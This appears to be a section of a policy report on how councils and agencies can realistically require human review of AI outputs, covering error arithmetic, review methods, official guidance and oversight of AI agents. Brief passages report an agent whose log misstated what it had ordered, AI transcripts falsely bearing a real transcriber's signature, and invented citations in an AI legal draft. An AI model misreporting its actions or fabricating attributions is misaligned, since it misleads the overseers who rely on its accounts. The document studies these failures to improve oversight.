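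Its result depends heavily on the developer's accuracy being hidden. De Chiara and colleagues find that if everyone could see that accuracy, operator liability would give both sides the right incentives, because customers would pay more for a better system and avoid a worse one. In practice, a council would need to know how often the tool is wrong on the kinds of cases the council handles, which it could not learn from a single score on a public benchmark.

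## What review can realistically be required

Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 care records, 5% of them contain a serious error, and the people who check them catch 60% of the wrong ones. The tool has produced 50 wrong records, the reviewers correct 30 of them, and 20 go into the files. Those 20 are the *residual error*, meaning the errors that remain in use after review:

residual error = number of outputs × error rate × share of errors missed

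These figures are only illustrative, but the formula shows which changes would help most.

| Error rate | Detection rate | Wrong records before review | Wrong records after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 1% | 60% | 10 | 4 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 7 |

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the last row is probably more realistic than the second. Even so, the better tool cuts the residual error from 20 to 7. Reviewers would have to catch 86% of the worse tool's errors to get the same result, but the doctors who checked AI replies to patients caught about a third.

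Checking 1,000 records takes 33 hours at two minutes each and 1,000 hours at an hour each. Suppose the longer check raises the detection rate from 30% to 90%. It then catches 30 more errors with the worse tool, at about 32 extra hours per error, and six more with the better tool, at about 161 extra hours per error. Whether that is too much time depends on the harm each error would do, as in the Learned Hand test.

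### When checking stops being worthwhile

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a sensible person would spend checking. In the model, finding an error that is present takes *κ* minutes on average and repairing it takes *R* minutes. If the error is missed, somebody loses *c* minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if the tool's error rate is above *κ*/(*c* − *R*). In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

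As long as a tool makes enough errors to be worth checking, a reviewer who perfectly balances her time against the harm from missed errors leaves the same share of records wrong however good the tool is, because she checks a better tool more briefly. Of 1,000 records, eight or nine would stay wrong whether the tool got 5% wrong or 1%. A better tool would save her time without making the records more accurate, until it was good enough for her to stop checking.

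Faster checking makes the files more accurate. If links to the recording cut the average time to find an error from five minutes to one, fewer than two records in 1,000 would stay wrong. The exact figures depend on how errors turn up during a search, and the share missed varied when Lijo tried other assumptions.

Reviewers also need to know the drafter's true error rate. Lijo tested this by having an AI reviewer, rather than a person, check figures in short financial briefs. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

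An office that wants to stop checking a tool's drafts first needs evidence that the tool's error rate is low enough. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, the office would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. If a missed error took up 100 hours instead of ten, the acceptable rate would be lower, and the office would need nearly 3,600.

### Five conditions for a fair duty

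A reviewer can fairly be required to check an output, or blamed for its errors, only if she can recognize those errors and act on them. To recognize them, she needs the source behind the output, the expertise to interpret that source and enough time to check the output against it. To act on them, she needs the authority to refuse the output and the freedom to do so without suffering for it.

An employer can test whether these conditions hold. The last column of the table draws partly on *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes measurable signs of competent review in software work.

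| Condition | What she is left with if it is missing | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | Judging whether the text sounds right | She can open the file or recording, and logs show that she does |
| Relevant expertise | Trusting the output or guessing | She finds planted errors when working without the AI |
| Enough time | Skimming | A competent colleague needs less time than the rota allows |
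| Authority to refuse | Objecting | Outputs she rejects do not take effect |
| No penalty for refusing | Weighing the case against her own interests | Targets count a refusal as finished work |

Employers can easily overlook the last condition because the penalty need not be a reprimand. A social worker who rejects a draft is also penalised if he has to write a new one at home that evening. The council should let him do that work during the day and reduce his other work to match. It can still require him to explain a refusal that makes no sense.

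A reviewer who lacks any of these conditions should say that she can't check the output rather than sign as if she had checked it. Whoever could have supplied what she lacked, usually the deployer, is then responsible for the missing check. If she has all five and approves an obviously false statement without opening the file, it is fair to blame her.

### What only the deployer or developer can see

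Suppose a tool makes serious errors in 2% of notes about one ethnic group and 4% of notes about another. A social worker who carefully checks 50 notes from each group would expect to find one error in the first set and two in the second, which is too few to show whether the error rates differ. The council would need to check more than 1,000 notes from each group to detect such a difference reliably.

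Results can also shift without any single output looking wrong. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable versions of the instructions and settings. All eight matched human coders' labels about equally often (68.2% to 70.3% of the time), but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the version.

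One MP asked for support for women facing violence at home and described a refuge in financial crisis. Five versions put the question under law and crime, and three put it under social welfare. A reviewer could reasonably approve either label. But together, such differences made international affairs the most common topic in three of the versions, in place of government operations. A council that sorted residents' complaints this way might change which problem looked most urgent just by editing a prompt.

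The deployer may also decide which outputs reach a reviewer. Yorke simulated a rule that sends an output to a person if the model's confidence score is below 0.99. Depending on the version, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41% of outputs. Some scores came from a point in the text before the model's final answer, so they may not have measured confidence in that answer. A reviewer who receives nine outputs out of 1,000 can't tell that another version would have sent her about 400 more.

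The developer should therefore publish error rates on realistic tasks and warn customers before changing the model. The deployer should run its own test cases before first use and after each update, compare results between groups, and tell reviewers what it finds. Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU policy documents. Under these, organisations are generally expected to provide testing and oversight, but are not consistently asked to report unstable answers or errors that several versions share.

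### Six ways to check an output

Checking every line means tracing each sentence to the source and then searching the source for anything the AI left out. The search takes most of the time because the reviewer may have to replay an hour-long conversation. Requiring this is reasonable for a court report about a child, but hardly for every home visit.

**Checking only the decisive claims** is much quicker. The reviewer lists the facts that would change the decision if false and compares them with the source. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for this kind of check in court cases that a defendant has not answered. The tool takes the legal requirements one at a time and cites the relevant documents. People who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and reviewed cases 24% to 34% faster.

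SNAP, the American food assistance programme, is a larger example. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6%, so many states want to check cases before paying. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways of choosing what to check: ranking cases by risk with a statistical model, flagging specific discrepancies with an AI system, or doing both. Among states where risk ranking alone and the combination each brought errors below 6%, risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much in the typical state.

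Part of that advantage comes from the study's assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. No AI system read a real case file for the study. The simulation also assumed that AI would miss a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it. The data cover only households that receive benefits, so they leave out families wrongly refused help.

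**Random audits** measure a tool's error rate but do little for the people whose records nobody audits. If 5% of 1,000 records are wrong, a thorough check of 100 would find about five errors and leave about 45 undetected. From those five, the council could estimate that between about 2% and 11% of all its records are wrong.

Random sampling works less well in a long document. If one sentence in a 50-sentence summary is false, checking five at random has a 10% chance of finding it. In a ten-sentence summary, the same number of checks has a 50% chance. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) recommends increasing the number of checks as the number of claims grows or limiting the length of the output. A shorter summary may leave more out, though.

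**A second reader** would help a great deal if the two readers' mistakes were unrelated. Two people who each miss 40% of errors would then both miss only 16%, leaving eight wrong records instead of 20. But the second reader often relies on the first, as the manager in Victoria apparently did.

A second AI model can read everything, but it misses errors too. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), even the combined findings of several AI reviews matched only 56.7% of the errors the researcher had planted. Agreement between versions of the same model is weaker evidence still. In Yorke's experiment, all eight versions gave the same label to 191 questions that the human coders had labelled differently.

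Checking an AI output against an independent source may help more than having a second person read it. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, describes an American case in which AI-generated court transcripts falsely carried a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber, who had not certified the documents.

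**Judging before seeing the output** suits questions of opinion, such as how risky a home is. The reviewer writes down her own view, then reads the AI's and explains any difference. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's estimates stayed closer to a suggested number if they saw it before the background information than if they saw it afterwards, though it still influenced those who saw it afterwards.

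AI advice can still influence reviewers who make their own judgment first. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave their own assessment, then moved on average about halfway towards the AI's. That is sensible if the advice is good, and if it is bad, an auditor can at least use the written first judgment to see how far the advice moved the reviewer.

**An appeal by the affected person** brings in facts that nobody in the office has. For it to work, the person must receive the output and the reasons for the decision, and someone who did not make the original decision must have the power to change it. But if 20 wrong records remain and a quarter of the people affected complain, 15 stay wrong. An appeal is a poor substitute for the other checks when harm comes quickly or the person is too ill, frightened or busy to complain.

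The right combination depends on how serious an error would be and how easily someone could undo it.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | A letter goes to the wrong team: random audits and a simple way to report mistakes | A printed leaflet has a wrong date: check the decisive claims before printing |
| Serious harm | An office stops a benefit but can keep paying during an appeal: check the decisive claims and offer a quick appeal | A court report recommends removing a child: judge first, check every line, use a second source and let the family respond beforehand |

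Whichever method an organisation uses, the version it releases must be the one that was approved. Hopkins also describes a Florida lawyer who told a court that he had found invented cases in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version, but somebody filed the uncorrected draft.

### One care record and one grant decision

The council's social worker could not replay five hour-long visits every evening, but he could do a shorter check that targets the likely harm. Before opening the draft, he would spend two minutes writing down the most important things the mother said. That list would probably include her fourteen months without a drink, so he would notice if the draft left them out. He would then mark the sentences that could lead someone to act against the family, starting with "Mother leaves child with neighbour when drinking", and replay the matching parts of the recording.

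If this takes eight minutes a visit, the council can put 40 minutes a day in the rota. The mother sees the note within a few days, while the recording still exists. The council compares a random sample of notes with the full recordings. Before the manager calls a child protection meeting, he rings the social worker or listens to the passage himself. That last check would take little time overall because managers call far fewer meetings than social workers write notes.

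Suppose a community theatre applies for £8,000 from a fund that received 300 applications and can afford to support 60. An AI tool ranks the theatre 70th. The stated reason is that the application "lacks evidence of local demand", though the evidence is in an attached letter.

Reading all 300 applications for half an hour each would take 150 hours. If the fund has that time, it should have assessors score every application before they see the AI's ranking. If it doesn't, assessors could do this for the 80 applications nearest the cut-off, which include the theatre's, and for 40 others chosen at random. That would take 60 hours. The random 40 would show whether the tool is also ranking good applications much further down.

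The fund could send rejected applicants the reason and give them two weeks to point out factual mistakes. It should hold back a little money until then so that it can still fund the theatre if an appeal succeeds. Cancelling an existing grant requires more care, since the grantee may have hired staff or taken leave relying on the money. An official should read the whole file and hear from the grantee before cancelling it.

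### What current guidance asks of staff

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026) requires documentation of what staff must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. In its example of a low-risk use, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. Sampling may be enough for repetitive work such as reading scanned text. This is a sensible way to check the decisive claims.

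The test before release is less satisfactory. The reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." A careful official with ten minutes and no access to the source could not honestly say this, and the document does not explain what should happen in that case. In many cases, sending or signing a document counts as reviewing it, so the record may show only that someone pressed "send". Higher-risk uses need "concrete mitigations and safeguards", but the document gives no examples.

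New Zealand's guidance, *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI* (Digital.govt.nz), places more emphasis on omissions. In its example, an official uses AI to summarise a public document for a website. The official should ask a colleague to review the summary, and publish it only after checking that it is accurate, culturally appropriate and not missing key context. These are good checks, but the example involves only public information, and the guidance does not explain who is competent to judge cultural fit. It refers staff with high-risk uses to their own agency's risk framework.

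*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a framework by 20 researchers rather than a rule for staff. It covers whether overseers have the right information, can notice and interpret warning signs, and have the authority and practical means to intervene. It separates the correction of single outputs from a systemic layer, in which developers and others look for patterns across many cases, and a compliance layer, which enforces rules and contracts. Unfairness between groups and gradual changes in performance belong mainly to those two higher layers.

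| Condition | Oregon | New Zealand | *Keeping an Eye on AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | Recommends citations and traceable sources | Staff should understand the data they provide | Yes |
| Relevant expertise | Requires a record of who may review | Suggests asking people who know the relevant viewpoint | Yes |
| Enough time | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, but gives no figures |
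| Authority to refuse | Only through a reference to another framework | Suggests not using AI, or adding oversight | Yes |
| No penalty for refusing | Not covered | Not covered | Warns about targets that reward quick acceptance |

Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that two official overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. These were documentation exercises and did not measure whether fewer errors got through. None of the three documents sets a minimum detection rate, which an organisation would need to decide whether its review is too weak to rely on.

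Under *Statement 10* of Australia's government standard, agencies must identify situations in which a supervisor might disengage and design the system to attract the supervisor's attention. Agencies should also record potentially harmful outputs so that people can contest them.

### When the AI acts in many steps

An *AI agent* carries out a series of actions, often without waiting for approval between them. In a benefits office, an agent might read a claim, email an employer, update the claimant's income, recalculate the award and send a letter. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 will be right about 82% of the time. A reviewer who reads the final letter may not see that the agent emailed the wrong employer at step two.

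The agent's account may also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people supervise an agent that used a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, but the browser showed only two. For the benefits office, this means checking the claimant's record and the sent email, not just the agent's summary.

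Making an agent's steps easier to read may not be enough for people to check its work accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier test, people found the fewest errors when they were shown a flowchart of the agent's process. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

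Even experts seldom watch agents closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced software developers, most of them at one company. The developers set limits beforehand, agreed plans with the agent and reviewed the finished work, but rarely monitored the agent in real time. They often treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, or accepted code because it passed its tests. When an agent fixed one fault, they felt they had to review everything again, because it might have changed something else.

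A caseworker has the same problem if she asks an agent to correct one date and it rewrites the whole letter. The system should show her every change since the version she approved. She also has fewer automatic tests than a programmer, since no test can establish whether a letter treats a claimant fairly.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three human roles. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Someone asked to approve all 20 steps would soon click "yes" out of habit. The office would do better to require approval before steps it cannot undo, such as sending the letter or stopping a payment, and to audit the rest from a record of the agent's actions. It should also block actions the agent never needs.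 Gaube and colleagues accept that people may be unable to oversee some complex agents in real time, in which case the safeguards have to be in place before the agent starts.

### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

In his paper on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green examined 41 policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect, so the policies legitimise faulty tools by giving agencies and the public a false sense of security. An agency can buy a bad system, promise that officials will check it, and blame those officials when it fails. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him on one practical reason oversight is difficult, which is that the overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

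The arithmetic at the start of this section shows how a check that catches only some errors can leave people worse off. If an agency accepts a tool with a 5% error rate because reviewers will catch 60% of the errors, 20 in every 1,000 decisions will still be wrong. Without the promise of a human check, the agency might have waited for a tool with a 1% error rate, which would make ten wrong decisions per 1,000 even without review. But if the agency would have bought the worse tool anyway, removing the reviewers would leave 50.

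Removing people would also remove their discretion. An official can see that a claimant missed a deadline because her son died, even if the software has no field for that. Call screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow risk scores that were wrong, and they narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Requiring everyone to follow the software would have prevented both.

Green proposes shifting the main burden from individual overseers to institutions, rather than simply leaving decisions to software. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works, and the public could review that case. Officials could then keep their discretion without the agency assuming that they catch most errors. The process would be slow, and a small council may lack the staff to produce good evidence, so councils that buy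 the same tool should be able to share tests. Each would still have to test its own reviewers, because reviewers' time and caseloads differ between councils.

### When a human check adds errors

If *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* is the share of errors reviewers correct and *f* is the share of correct outputs they spoil, review increases the total number of errors when:

(1 − *e*) × *f* > *e* × *d*

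If 1% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of those errors, they correct three errors in every 1,000 outputs. They do more harm than good if they introduce errors into more than three of the 990 correct outputs. This comparison treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. Catching one wrongful refusal of housing may matter more than introducing several misspelt street names.

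There is a good case for dropping the individual check when the task has a clear right answer, measured error rates are very low, mistakes are easy to reverse, and reviewers have no information that the tool lacks. Copying typed figures from a standard form might qualify, and so might paying a claim that plainly meets every condition. Refusing benefits because a claimant seems dishonest would not qualify, however accurate the tool appeared on average.

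In Britain, dropping the check would also mean that the four legal safeguards apply to any significant decision. The office should continue its random audits, because an update could raise the tool's error rate at any time and nobody would be reading the individual outputs.
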